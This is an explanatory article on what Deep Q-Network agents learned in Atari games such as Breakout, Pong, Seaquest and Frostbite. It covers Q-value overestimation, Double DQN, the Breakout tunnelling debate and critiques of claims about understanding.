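# Strategies and representations learned by Deep Q-Network agents on Atari games

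## What a Deep Q-Network computes and what can be examined in it

The Deep Q-Network (DQN) is a neural network developed by DeepMind that learned to play Atari 2600 video games from the screen image and changes in the score. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the first version, which was trained on seven games. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) introduced a larger network, trained from scratch on each of 49 games. It achieved more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of them.

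DQN uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself to collect more of them. Nobody showed it examples of good play or programmed into it what a ball or a brick is. That made its scores remarkable, but researchers could not tell from the scores alone what the network had learned. An agent could score highly in the brick-breaking game Breakout by grasping how balls bounce, or by learning a large stock of reflexes that happen to work on the screens that normally come up. The DeepMind researchers offered some first answers in 2013 and 2015, and other groups have since tested, extended and disputed them.

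### One decision, from pixels to joystick

The Atari's picture changes 60 times a second. DQN picks an action at every fourth frame and holds it until the next choice, which makes 15 decisions a second. For each decision, the program converts the picture to greyscale and shrinks it from 210 by 160 pixels to 84 by 84. It also merges each frame with the one before, because the console could draw only a few moving objects at once, so some games show certain objects only on alternate frames. Then it stacks the four most recent of these grey pictures, because a single picture would show where a ball is but not which way it is moving.

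Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), who replicated the 2015 work in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, point out that the network's input is the last four frames on which the agent acted, not four consecutive frames of the game. The input therefore covers about a quarter of a second. The network has no other memory, so earlier events affect its choice only if their effects are still visible in those frames.

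The stack of 28,224 numbers passes through three convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input and records how strongly the input at each position matches each filter. DQN's first layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, and the second and third have 64 smaller filters each. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as input, so a unit in the third layer responds to a region of 36 by 36 pixels, a little under a fifth of the picture. The network can combine information from opposite ends of the screen only in the next layer, which has 512 hidden units that each take input from the whole third layer. Most of the later analyses treat the pattern of activations across these 512 units as the network's representation of a game state.

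The output layer turns the 512 activations into one number, called a Q-value, for each available action. There are four actions in Breakout and 18 in the submarine game Seaquest. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, except when it occasionally moves at random. During training, the chance of a random move fell from 100% to 10%, which kept the agent encountering new situations. Mnih and colleagues set it to 5% when they tested the trained agent in 2015. At 15 decisions a second, that is about one random choice every 1.3 seconds, so a move that looks clever or stupid in a recording may have been random.

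The 2013 network was a smaller version of the same design, with two convolutional layers and 256 hidden units.

### What a Q-value predicts

A Q-value is a prediction of return: the sum of the rewards still to come if the agent takes this action now and plays its best afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. If *r*₀ is the reward that follows the current decision, *r*₁ the reward after the next one, and so on, the return is

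*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is 0.99. The largest Q-value in a state is the state value, written *V*.

Nobody can hand the network the true return for every move, so the training method, Q-learning, builds a substitute out of what happened one step later. For an action *a* that led from state *s* to state *s′* with reward *r*, the target is

*y* = *r* + 0.99 × max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

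with the maximum taken over all the actions *a′* available in *s′*. Training draws past moves at random from a store (the replay memory) and computes their targets with an older copy of the network (the target network). It then shifts the network's weights slightly, in the direction that shrinks the squared difference between the prediction *Q*(*s*, *a*) and the target *y*.

Suppose the network predicts 5.0 for a move that breaks a brick, and the best Q-value in the next state is 4.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 4.5, or about 5.46, so the update raises the prediction slightly. Most of that target is itself a prediction, so a set of Q-values can be consistent from one moment to the next and still be wrong about the game.

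During training, DeepMind treated each lost life as the end of an episode, even if the game went on. The target at the end of an episode is the reward alone, so the network in effect learned to predict the return up to the next lost life. Roderick and colleagues trained without this rule and found that the agent progressed more slowly at first in Breakout and played worse throughout in Seaquest.

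The discount factor determines how much future rewards contribute to a Q-value. Each decision of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.99, so after 100 decisions, or 6.7 seconds at 15 decisions a second, the weight is about 37%. It falls to 5% after 20 seconds and 1% after 30. The weight never reaches zero, but a manoeuvre can change the Q-values appreciably if its reward comes within several seconds and hardly at all if the reward comes after a minute. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues noted that their agent was far from human performance on Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and attributed this to the need for strategies over long time scales. A short horizon would fit that explanation, though they did not test it separately.

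### Four games and their clipped scores

Four games recur in the analyses. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of coloured bricks. The player scores by knocking out bricks and loses one of five lives for each missed ball. Farama's *Breakout*, part of the documentation for the software researchers use to run these games, also suggests breaking through the wall so that the ball can hit bricks from the other side. DQN became best known for tunnelling, in which the player clears a column at the side of the wall to get the ball through.

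Pong is a simple table tennis game. The agent moves the right-hand paddle up and down, the console moves the left-hand one, and whoever gets the ball past the other scores a point. The winning score is 21, according to the manual for the 2600 cartridge, Atari's *Video Olympics* (1978).

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, torpedoes sharks and enemy submarines, picks up divers, and must surface before the oxygen runs out. In Space Invaders, the player moves a laser cannon along the ground and shoots at rows of descending invaders, with a few bunkers in between. When the player clears the screen, a new set of invaders appears. The game ends when the invaders land or enemy fire takes the player's last life.

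The size of scores varies enormously from game to game. To make the same training settings work for all of them, DeepMind clipped the rewards during training, counting every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1. Atari's rules for Breakout give seven points for a red or orange brick, four for a yellow or green one and one for an aqua or blue one, but in training each brick counts as +1. Farama's *Seaquest* lists 20 points for a shark early in the game and up to 1,000 for a rescued diver, and these also count as +1 each. In Space Invaders, the back rows are worth more points than the front ones, but clipping removes that difference too. Only Pong's rewards are unchanged, because its points are already scored one at a time.

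Reward clipping affects how to interpret all of the network's outputs. In Breakout, a Q-value estimates how many bricks the agent will break, discounted for delay, regardless of their colour. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that clipping could hurt performance, because the agent cannot tell a large reward from a small one. The seven-point bricks are at the top of the wall, but training rewarded all bricks equally, so their higher point value cannot explain why the agent might send the ball there. The reason may be, for instance, how quickly bricks break once the ball is above them. The published scores use the real points, so they measure something slightly different from what training rewarded.

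### What researchers can measure

DQN is model-free, meaning it learns from experience of the game without building an explicit model of how the game works. Training never requires the network to predict the next screen. DeepMind supplied the images, the score, the number of available actions and the count of lives, but no ball coordinates, object labels or rules for how a ball bounces. When the agent acts, the network computes Q-values from pixels in a single pass, without simulating possible futures. Its hidden layers may still carry information about where the ball is or where it is heading. Any such information is a by-product of learning to predict return, and finding it requires measurement.

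Researchers can watch the agent play and count how often it does particular things. They can plot its Q-values and state values against the events on the screen. They can record the hidden activations, then look for game states that produce similar patterns, or check whether the activations vary with some game variable, such as the height of the ball. They can also alter the input, for example by blurring one patch of the screen, and measure how much the outputs change. Collecting the data is comparatively easy, since a program can save every number in the network at every step. It is harder to justify going from those numbers to claims that the agent has a "plan", "expects" something or "knows" something.

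### Five meanings of "it understands the game"

Someone who says that DQN understands Breakout may have any of five claims in mind.

1. It behaves in a certain way. It digs a tunnel, say, or surfaces for oxygen in time. Recordings of play can establish this, provided somebody counts how often it happens and does not just choose the best clip. When Mnih and colleagues credited DQN in 2015 with a "relatively long-term strategy" in Breakout, their evidence was of this kind.

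2. It predicts return accurately. The same paper makes this claim about DQN's state values and Q-values. A direct check would compare each prediction with the clipped, discounted return that the agent went on to collect. A curve that rises and falls at sensible moments is weaker evidence, because it can have the right shape and the wrong height.

3. It groups states by what matters for play. Two screens that look different, but promise similar rewards or call for the same move, produce similar activations in the hidden layer.

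4. It uses the relevant objects. The position of the ball changes the Q-values because the network responds to the ball, and not because it responds to some other patch of pixels that usually varies along with it. To tell these apart, a researcher has to change one and hold the other still.

5. Its skill survives a change to the game, such as a wall with some bricks missing, a paddle at a different height or an opponent that moves in an unfamiliar way.

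Evidence for one of these may provide little support for another. Even a network whose predictions become more accurate can start choosing worse actions, as Roderick and colleagues show with a small made-up example. Suppose the true Q-values of two actions are 2 and 3. A network that estimates them at 0 and 1 picks the right action. After more training, it estimates them at 2 and 1. Its total error has fallen, but it now picks the wrong action. This matters in Atari games because the Q-values of different actions are close together whenever the choice makes little difference to the next few seconds, so a small error can change which action the network picks.

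A network could group Space Invaders screens neatly by expected reward because it represents roughly how many invaders remain. Sensible grouping therefore doesn't show that the network uses information about individual objects, such as the shots falling toward the cannon.

An agent that had learned only good responses to familiar screens could reliably tunnel through the bricks in Breakout and predict its return well, yet fail as soon as someone moved the bricks. The two DeepMind papers give no evidence on whether their agents would fail this way, because both report scores only on the unmodified games the agents had trained on. Test games differed from one another only through random moves and, in the 2015 paper, a varying number of idle frames at the start.

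## Curves of predicted value in Seaquest, Breakout and Pong, 2013 to 2015

DeepMind first published DQN's predictions during play in 2013, in a graph of its predicted state value over a short stretch of Seaquest. It added graphs for Breakout and Pong in 2015. Each graph comes with a few screenshots, so readers can match rises and falls in the prediction to events in the game.

### A torpedo in Seaquest

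The 2013 graph covers 30 frames, which is half a second of play if these are the console's own frames, or two seconds if they are the frames on which the agent acted. Mnih and colleagues marked three points on it. At point A, an enemy has appeared on the left of the screen and the predicted value has jumped. The agent then fires a torpedo, and the value peaks at point B, when the torpedo is about to hit. By point C, the enemy has disappeared and the value is back roughly where it started.

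Discounting and reward clipping explain this shape. A hit that is certain to come 15 decisions later adds about 0.86 to the return, while an immediate hit adds 1. The predicted value should therefore rise most when the enemy appears and a little more as the torpedo approaches. After the agent scores, the reward no longer counts toward future return, so the prediction should drop by about 1.

Enemies appear throughout Seaquest, so a good prediction already allows for future ones. The jump at A means the network's output responded to this particular enemy's arrival, or to something else on the screen that changed at the same moment. Mnih and colleagues concluded that DQN could learn "how the value function evolves for a reasonably complex sequence of events". The timing of the curve supports this conclusion for one enemy and one torpedo.

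### The breakthrough in Breakout

The Breakout graph in the 2015 paper marks four moments. At the first two, the agent is clearing bricks at the lowest level and the state value is about 17. At the third, the ball is about to break through to the top of the wall and the value has risen to about 21. At the fourth, the ball is through and the value is above 23. From then on, the ball bounces around the upper part of the wall and breaks many bricks without the paddle's help. Mnih and colleagues also note that each smaller peak in the curve corresponds to a brick.

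A simple model turns these values into a rate of scoring. Suppose the agent breaks one brick now and another every *n* decisions, for ever. The return is then

*V* = 1 + 0.99ⁿ + 0.99²ⁿ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

and solving for *n* gives the interval between bricks that would justify each prediction.

| Moment in the graph | State value | Decisions per brick | Seconds per brick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing the lowest bricks | about 17 | 6.0 | 0.40 |
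| About to break through | about 21 | 4.9 | 0.32 |
| Ball above the wall | just over 23 | 4.4 | 0.29 |

Because of reward clipping, the rise from 17 to 23 reflects faster rewards, not dearer bricks.

The model assumes that bricks break at a constant rate, but the rate is about to change at this point in the graph. Bricks break at irregular intervals, the wall eventually runs out, and the agent may lose the ball, which ended the return during training. A value of 17 would also fit 30 decisions, or two seconds, without breaking a brick, followed by a breakthrough to a state worth 23, since 0.99³⁰ × 23 is about 17. Similarly, 21 would fit a breakthrough nine decisions away. Slow scoring followed by faster scoring seems more likely than a steady brick every 0.4 seconds, which looks quick for a ball that usually has to return to the paddle between bricks. Alternatively, the prediction may have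 been too high.

According to DeepMind's caption, the value rises to 21 "in anticipation of breaking out". The rise does come before the rewards, but Q-learning can produce such a rise without simulating where the ball will go. Many quick rewards follow the screens just after a breakthrough, so training raises the predictions for those screens. These predictions are used in the targets for the screens one decision earlier, so the predictions for those screens rise too, and the same process repeats for the screens before them. After enough training, a screen with a nearly open column gets a high value as soon as it appears.

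### Two actions in Pong

For Pong, DeepMind plotted the Q-values of individual actions. At the first marked moment, the ball is moving towards the agent's paddle on the right and every action has a value of about 0.7. At the second, the agent has begun to move the paddle towards the ball. The value of "up" stays high, while that of "down" falls to −0.9. At the third, the paddle hits the ball. The predictions keep rising until the fourth, when the ball reaches the left edge of the screen and the values of all the actions reflect that the agent is about to win a point.

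The curves stay together for so long because a Q-value is the expected return from taking one action now and playing as well as possible afterwards. Suppose, as a simplification, that the paddle moves one fixed step per decision and needs five steps up to meet a ball that will arrive in 20 decisions. Moving down once leaves 19 decisions for six steps up, so "up" and "down" have nearly the same expected return. If the ball will arrive in six decisions, moving down once leaves only five decisions for six steps up, and the agent loses the point.

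The size of the drop is harder to interpret. A lost point ten decisions away contributes about −0.90 to the return, which matches the graph. But Pong continues after a lost point, and the return includes later points too. An agent that wins most of its rallies should recover some of the loss, so −0.9 may be too low.

*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) starts from the same feature of these games. In the driving game Enduro, they note, steering left or right matters only when a collision is imminent. Their network estimates the value of the state separately from the relative merit of each action, then combines the two into Q-values. They tested it in a small artificial maze where they could compute the exact Q-values. With five actions, it learned at about the same speed as an ordinary network. When they added actions that did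 nothing, for a total of 10 or 20, it learned the values faster than the ordinary network.

### The claim of accurate prediction

The Breakout and Pong graphs in the 2015 paper cannot establish that DQN predicted values accurately, although the paper uses them to illustrate how DQN's representations allow it to "accurately predict state and action values". Each graph shows a single stretch of play that the researchers selected, and neither includes the return that the agent went on to collect. When the agent predicted a value of 17 in Breakout, for example, the discounted rewards that followed might have totalled 17 or 10.

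In 2013, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind also tracked the network's predictions throughout training. They collected a fixed set of game states with a random player and regularly computed the average of the highest Q-value in each state. They wanted a steadier measure of progress than the score, which fluctuated because a small change in the network's weights can lead the agent to quite different situations. The average prediction rose smoothly, but this could happen either because play improved or because the predictions drifted upwards on their own.

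### How taking a maximum inflates the values

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) explains how Q-learning itself can cause such a drift. Each training target includes the highest Q-value in the next state, and the highest of several imperfect estimates tends to be too high.

Suppose all four actions in some Breakout state have a true value of 5.0, and the network estimates them at 4.6, 5.3, 4.9 and 5.2. The estimates are right on average, but their maximum is 5.3, so the target includes 5.3 instead of 5.0. The low estimates don't offset this error, because the target uses only the highest one.

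More generally, if *m* actions are equally good and the errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by (*m* − 1)/(*m* + 1) on average. The excess is 0.6 for the four actions in Breakout and about 0.89 for the 18 in Seaquest. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver also proved a lower limit that holds whatever causes the errors. If the estimates are right on average and their mean squared error is *C*, the highest is too high by at least √(*C*/(*m* − 1)). Too little data, or a network that fits the data imperfectly, is therefore enough to cause overestimation, even without randomness in the game.

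The error also accumulates, because an inflated value enters the target for the preceding state. If noise raised the maximum by 0.05 at every step of an endless game, with a discount factor of 0.99, the predictions would settle about 5 too high (0.05 × 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 4.95).

Their remedy, Double DQN, separates choosing the best action from valuing it. The current network picks the action in the next state that it rates highest, and the older target network supplies that action's value:

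*y* = *r* + 0.99 × *Q*_old(*s′*, *a*\*), where *a*\* is the action with the highest *Q*_current(*s′*, *a′*)

In the example above, the current network would pick the action it estimates at 5.3. If the older copy's errors were unrelated to the current network's, its estimate of that action would be as likely to fall below 5.0 as above it. In practice, the two networks share much of their training history, so some of their errors coincide and some of the overestimation remains.

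### Predicted and achieved returns

To measure the inflation in DQN's predicted values, van Hasselt and colleagues trained the agent under DeepMind's 2015 conditions with six random seeds. At regular intervals they let it play for 125,000 steps and averaged its highest Q-value at each step. After training, they ran the best version of the agent for several episodes, computed the discounted return that followed each state, and averaged those returns. If the predictions were unbiased, the average Q-value at the end of training should have matched the average return.

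DQN's predicted values ended up consistently higher than the true values. "Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" plots six games, and in two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the predictions rose so high that the graphs use a logarithmic scale. The paper shows the sizes of the gaps only as curves, not in a table, but it reports that DQN overestimated in all 49 games by varying amounts. In Pong, the overestimate was slight.

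The 49 games include Breakout, so the values of 17 and 23 in the 2015 graph were probably too high, and the brick intervals calculated from them too short. If the true value after the breakthrough was 20, the interval would be 5.1 decisions instead of 4.4. The comparison cannot be used to correct the graph exactly, because the error at one moment in one episode may differ from the average over all the states the agent visited, in which errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

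Asterix and Wizard of Wor also show that a rising average prediction can be a bad sign, since scores in both games fell when the predictions rose sharply. With Double DQN, the predictions stayed much closer to the achieved returns and learning was more stable. On a scale where random play is 0% and the human tester is 100%, the median score across the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. Scores rose from 5,286 to 7,995 in Seaquest, from about 1,976 to 3,155 in Space Invaders and from 18.9 to the maximum of 21 in Pong, but fell from 401 to 375 in Breakout.

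*Averaged-DQN* (Anschel, Baram and Shimkin, 2016) aimed to reduce the noise in the value estimates directly. It kept DQN's single maximum but took it over the average of the estimates from several recent copies of the network, so that some of the errors cancelled before the maximum could select them. Each of the three games tested had seven training trials. The table gives average scores after 120 million frames, with the standard deviation between trials in brackets.

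| Game | DQN | Average of 10 networks | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 245 (125) | 382 (24) | 1.7 |
| Seaquest | 3,775 (1,576) | 9,962 (1,947) | 68 |
| Asterix | 196 (80) | 8,008 (244) | 210 |

In all three games, averaging more networks lowered the predictions and raised the scores. If DQN's higher predictions had reflected better play, the scores should have fallen too. In Asterix, plain DQN collapsed late in training and finished slightly below random play. Van Hasselt and colleagues' final scores would not show such a collapse, because they came from the best version of the agent at any point in training.

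### Why inflated values can still rank actions well

The agent chooses the action with the highest Q-value, so adding the same amount to every Q-value would not change its choice. In Pong, if the agent predicted 0.7 for "up" and −0.9 for another action, adding 2 to both would give 2.7 and 1.1, and it would still press "up". Van Hasselt and colleagues report that DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating values.

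In practice, however, overestimation is uneven. Anschel and colleagues argue that it is larger in states where the actions have similar values and in states at the start of a long sequence of decisions. Whether it changes the agent's choice depends on the action gap, the difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values. When the ball is close in Pong, the gap between "up" and "down" is about 1.6, so only a large error could reverse their order. In Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found that a network trained with Double DQN had an average gap of roughly 0.04 and an average state value of about 15, so an uneven error of 0.3% of the state value could change the network's choice.

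If the gap really is that small, a single wrong choice barely reduces the discounted return, but losing 0.04 at every decision would reduce it by up to 4. Experiments in *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) indicate that the gap is central to the performance of agents that choose actions by approximate values. A small change to the training rule widened the gap and significantly improved performance.

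The drop in the Pong graph is better evidence about DQN's choices than the height of the Breakout curve. The drop compares the predicted values of two actions in the same state, so any overestimation they share cancels out. It is also far larger than the typical gap between actions in a game like Seaquest. The Breakout curve compares different states, so uneven overestimation could account for part of its rise.

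### Later measurements

Because clipping limits the agent's reward to 1 per decision, no true Q-value can exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 100, so predictions above 100 can be identified as errors without any record of achieved returns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) used this limit to test many variants of DQN on 57 games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each. When the network being trained supplied its own targets, with no separate target network, 61% of runs produced impossible values at some point. Choosing the action with an older copy but valuing it with the current network reduced this to 33%. The most stable variants took their values from a target network, as the 2015 DQN and Double DQN do.

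Predictions frequently exceeded a million and then typically came back below 100. The runs were short, at about 20 million frames against DeepMind's 200 million, and many used settings that DeepMind's agents did not. The limit of 100 is also very loose. The Breakout values of 17 to 23 would fall below it even if they were three times too high.

In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained Double DQN five times on each of 57 games and averaged the difference between each prediction and the return that followed it. Double DQN, introduced in 2015 to correct overestimation, still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where the 2015 version had scored zero. The setup differed from DeepMind's in several ways, including the optimiser and the rule that an episode lasts until the game is over, so the size of the errors cannot be applied directly to the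 2015 agents.

Their own method trains two sets of Q-values, each used to compute the other's targets. The two sets share all the hidden layers but have separate output layers. The method reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and improved play in 47. On the paper's summary measure, an average across games that excludes extremes, it scored 31% above Double DQN.

Making the two sets of Q-values more independent lowered the predictions further without improving the agent. With entirely separate networks, overestimation often turned into underestimation, and the advantage over Double DQN shrank to 23%. In a smaller test on 11 games, Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each set its own store of past moves. In the version with shared layers, this brought the average error closer to zero, but the scores were slightly worse.

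## The Breakout tunnel, 2014 to 2018

The best-known evidence about what DQN learned is a short video, released by DeepMind with the 2015 paper, of the agent tunnelling through the bricks in Breakout. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a study of how researchers interpret Atari agents, calls tunnelling one of the most high-profile cases of explaining an agent's behaviour in human concepts. The video is compatible both with the view that the agent planned the tunnel and with the view that tunnelling was a well-rewarded habit, and people have held each.

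### What DeepMind showed

The video shows DQN after 100, 200, 400 and 600 episodes of training. By the last stage, the agent opens a column at the side of the wall and the ball knocks out bricks from behind. In the paper, Mnih and colleagues cited this as a "relatively long-term strategy" and called it "the optimal strategy" for Breakout. But they added that games demanding longer-range planning, such as Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game in which points are rare, remained a major challenge for every existing agent, including DQN.

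A viewer cannot tell from four moments in training how often the agent tunnelled, or whether a second agent, trained from a different random start, would have done the same. The paper gives an average score for Breakout but no count of tunnels.

Mnih and colleagues also did not compare tunnelling with other strategies to establish that it was optimal. A brick earns the same points whenever it breaks, so two agents that both clear the wall finish with the same score, whether or not they tunnel. Tunnelling helps the score indirectly, because the agent cannot miss the ball while the ball is above the wall, and a faster agent breaks more bricks before the five-minute limit that DeepMind set for test games. Speed matters directly for discounted return, which DQN learned to maximise, because early bricks count for more. Tunnelling may well be the best strategy by that measure.

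### From "long-term" to "realizes"

DeepMind presented its work as progress towards general intelligence before the 2015 paper. UCL ELLIS's *General Artificial Intelligence* (2014) announced a lecture by co-founder Demis Hassabis at University College London on 9 May 2014 and advertised "high profile breakthroughs towards general AI".

The claims about Breakout grew stronger in February 2015. In *From Pixels to Actions*, a post on Google's research blog, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) wrote that DQN had come up with "surprisingly far-sighted strategies" in certain games, which let it achieve "the maximum attainable score", and they gave the tunnel as their example. The DQN paper, which both men co-wrote, called the strategy "relatively long-term" and didn't claim a maximum score.

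DQN's published average of 401 points does not support that claim. In the Atari 2600 version of Breakout, each column of the wall has two bricks worth one point, two worth four and two worth seven, for a total of 24 points. The wall has 18 columns, so it is worth 432 points, and the game's two walls together are worth 864. DeepMind's caption to the video gives the maximum for one screen as 448, which cannot be right because 448 is not a multiple of 24. The number may come from the original arcade machine, whose eight rows of 14 bricks, worth one, three, five or seven points each, total 448. DQN's average is less than the value of one full wall, though the agent may have scored higher in individual games.

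Some of the press coverage was more careful than the blog. In *Google's Artificial Intelligence Masters Classic Atari Video Games*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2015) repeated DeepMind's statement that the computer "finds and exploits the optimal strategy" after 600 episodes. He also warned that deep learning seemed suited to things people do without much thinking, and that its prospects for high-level reasoning were much less clear. CinemaBlend's *Google's DeepMind Artificial Intelligence Taught Itself To Play Breakout*, which retold a New Scientist report, said 600 games instead of 600 episodes. The training program ended an episode whenever a life was lost. If DeepMind's caption counted episodes the same way, 600 episodes would be about 120 games of five lives each.

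The strongest wording comes from another widely circulated video, which the psychologist Gary Marcus quotes in *Deep Learning* (2018). According to the video's commentary, after 240 minutes of training the system "realizes" that digging a tunnel is the most effective way to beat the game. Mnih and colleagues had written only that the agent learned a strategy. "Realizes" implies a moment of insight, which footage of the agent's play could not show.

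### How Q-learning can produce a tunnel

Q-learning can produce tunnelling starting from an accident, without the agent planning a tunnel. Early in training, most of DQN's moves are random. The agent returns the ball from many positions, the wall wears away unevenly, and eventually the ball passes through a gap and breaks several bricks in quick succession.

Those quick rewards raise the predicted values of earlier screens through the same backward updating that can explain the rise in the Breakout value curve. Repeated updates carry the increase back along the ball's flight to the moment the paddle hit it, and then to the moves that put the paddle in the right place. The agent comes to prefer those moves and breaks through more often, which adds more examples of breakthroughs to the replay memory.

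If the network stored a separate value for each screen, the increase could travel back only one decision each time the program refreshed the target network. It can spread faster because all screens share the same weights. Mnih and colleagues pointed out that an update that raises the value of one screen often raises the values of the next screen too. They were explaining why Q-learning with a neural network can become unstable, but sharing weights can also help the agent learn about a long sequence of shots.

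Discounting limits how early the reward for breaking through can influence the agent's choices. Suppose that getting the ball above the wall yields six bricks more in discounted return than ordinary play, roughly the rise in the Breakout value curve. Suppose also that the ball returns to the paddle every 30 decisions, or two seconds. The last column of the table shows the discounted return lost by wasting one shot, which delays the breakthrough by another 30 decisions.

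| Shots before the breakthrough | Decisions | Weight of the payoff | Added return, in bricks | Cost of one wasted shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 74% | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 90 | 40% | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 180 | 16% | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 300 | 5% | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A column is six bricks deep, so an agent that never missed its target would hit the first brick about six shots before the ball went through. From there, the reward for breaking through still adds about one brick to the return, and a wasted shot lowers the return by 0.3 of a brick. If stray shots stretch the digging to ten shots, the reward is 300 decisions away and is discounted to about 5% of its value. A wasted shot then lowers the return by less than a tenth of a brick, and errors in the Q-values could easily hide a difference that small.

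The early shots also earn rewards of their own, however, because every brick in the column gives +1 in training, like any other brick. Kumaran and Hassabis began their post with a human player who maximises the overall score "at the expense of more immediate rewards". Digging a tunnel in Breakout requires little or no such sacrifice. Montezuma's Revenge is much harder for this kind of learning because random play hardly ever reaches the first reward, so the updates have no reward to carry back to earlier moves.

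*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) says the tunnel could mean either that the agent plans many steps ahead or that the only intelligence lies in the design of the training process, which encourages delayed gratification. To support the second reading, it reports that Breakout agents trained for 200 epochs failed to press the fire button to launch a new ball after losing one. They had learned to do this early on, but skilled agents seldom lose the ball, so the situation became rare in later training. This failure is good evidence that the agents' skill depended on how often they met a situation, but weaker evidence about tunnelling, since a network could track gaps in the wall and still forget how to launch a ball.

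The value-update account explains how the behaviour could arise, but not what the network has learned to recognise. Its Q-values might depend on where the gap is relative to the ball, or on how many bricks are missing from one side of the wall, regardless of exactly where the holes are. Or the agent might have learned a routine of paddle movements that sends the ball to the same side whatever the wall looks like, with the tunnel as a by-product. All three could produce the play in the video on the standard board, where every game begins with the same full wall.

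### Searching for digging with DQNViz

The DeepMind video showed selected moments. *DQNViz* (Wang, Gou and colleagues, 2018) presents a visual tool that lets researchers search whole stretches of Breakout training for recurring behaviour. The tool records the agent's action and reward at every step and displays 25,000 steps at a time. Users can search these records with regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, and replay the matching moments as video.

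One template in Wang, Gou and colleagues' slides matches successive rewards of 1, 1, 4, 4, 7 and 7 points, with nothing scored in between. These are the values of the six rows from bottom to top, so the template matches a ball that moves straight up through the wall. Another matches five or more seven-point bricks in succession, the pattern expected when the ball bounces behind the wall. According to *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, the agent's core behaviours during training included "digging", "bouncing", "repeating" and "hesitating".

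A match for the digging template does not guarantee a tunnel. The reward depends on a brick's height but not its column, so the six bricks could come from different parts of the wall. The template also misses a tunnel if the ball breaks a brick elsewhere during the digging. Counting tunnels would require checking the matches in the replay and looking for tunnels the template missed.

Wang, Gou and colleagues attributed one unsuccessful training run to two patterns of movement, hesitating and repeating. A hesitating agent jitters the paddle left and right, while a repeating agent goes through the same cycle of movements over and over. DQN's design makes such loops possible. Its input covers only about a quarter of a second, so the network has no record of earlier cycles. If the game returns to exactly the same state, with the same four frames as input, the network computes the same Q-values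 and picks the same action, so the loop continues until a random move breaks it.

Random moves can also interrupt a well-aimed paddle movement and lose a life. Wang, Gou and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that detects unproductive patterns and makes random moves to break them. They compared it with fixed rates of random moves over 25,000 steps, averaging ten runs of each. The last column of the table shows the total reward divided by the number of episodes.

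| When the agent moves at random | Random moves | Episodes | Total reward | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 1,269 | 16.6 | 4,199 | 253 |
| 2% of the time | 492 | 9.9 | 3,781 | 382 |
| When a pattern search finds it stuck | 503 | 11.4 | 4,899 | 430 |

The agent with the pattern search collected 30% more reward than the 2% agent, with almost the same number of random moves. This is probably because the 2% agent lost fewer lives than the 5% agent but spent longer stuck in loops. An agent that was always working towards the next brick should not need outside help to escape a loop. But the loops don't prove that the network ignores the layout of the wall, because even a network that represented every brick correctly could get stuck if it had no memory of the last few seconds.

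### Frostbite and the argument over models

The cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) made a broader argument about DQN in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, which distinguished pattern recognition from model-building. A pattern recogniser finds features that go with a label or a high reward, whereas a learner with a model has some account of what causes what, and can use it to explain events, imagine alternatives and plan. They argued that human thought is fundamentally model-building, and used another game, Frostbite, to show how differently DQN learned.

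In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, then has to get inside before time runs out. After training on about 924 hours of the game, DQN achieved less than 10% of the performance of DeepMind's professional tester, who had practised for about two hours. Later variants reached 83% and 96% of the tester's performance, but they also needed long training. One of them reached 46% after 231 hours and was below 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play.

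Two of the paper's authors tried the game after watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Within 15 to 20 minutes of practice, one scored 7,810 points and the other 6,710, compared with the professional's average of 4,335. This was an informal test of two adults, and single high scores are not directly comparable with an average over 30 games, but the difference in practice time is very large.

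Lake and colleagues anticipated the objection that the comparison was unfair because people bring years of experience to a new game and DQN starts from nothing. They agreed that people have this advantage, and argued that if people learn quickly because of what they already know, a machine meant to learn like a person needs some way to acquire and use that kind of knowledge.

They also imagined giving a Frostbite player new goals, such as getting the lowest possible score, collecting as many fish as possible or touching every ice floe exactly once. A person who understands the game can attempt any of these immediately. DQN would need retraining because its outputs estimate return for only one reward rule. Lake and colleagues predicted that changing the colour or appearance of objects would also have "devastating consequences" for an agent that was not retrained. The difficulty with new goals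 follows from the meaning of a Q-value, but the effect of changing appearances depends on which features of the image the network has learned to use.

Lake and colleagues' analysis of Frostbite's rewards also applies to the Breakout tunnel. Frostbite awards points for each active ice floe, which gives DQN small goals on the way to the igloo. Without these points, they argued, the agent would have to move randomly until it happened to complete an igloo. In Breakout, the agent similarly earns points for breaking bricks at every stage of digging the tunnel.

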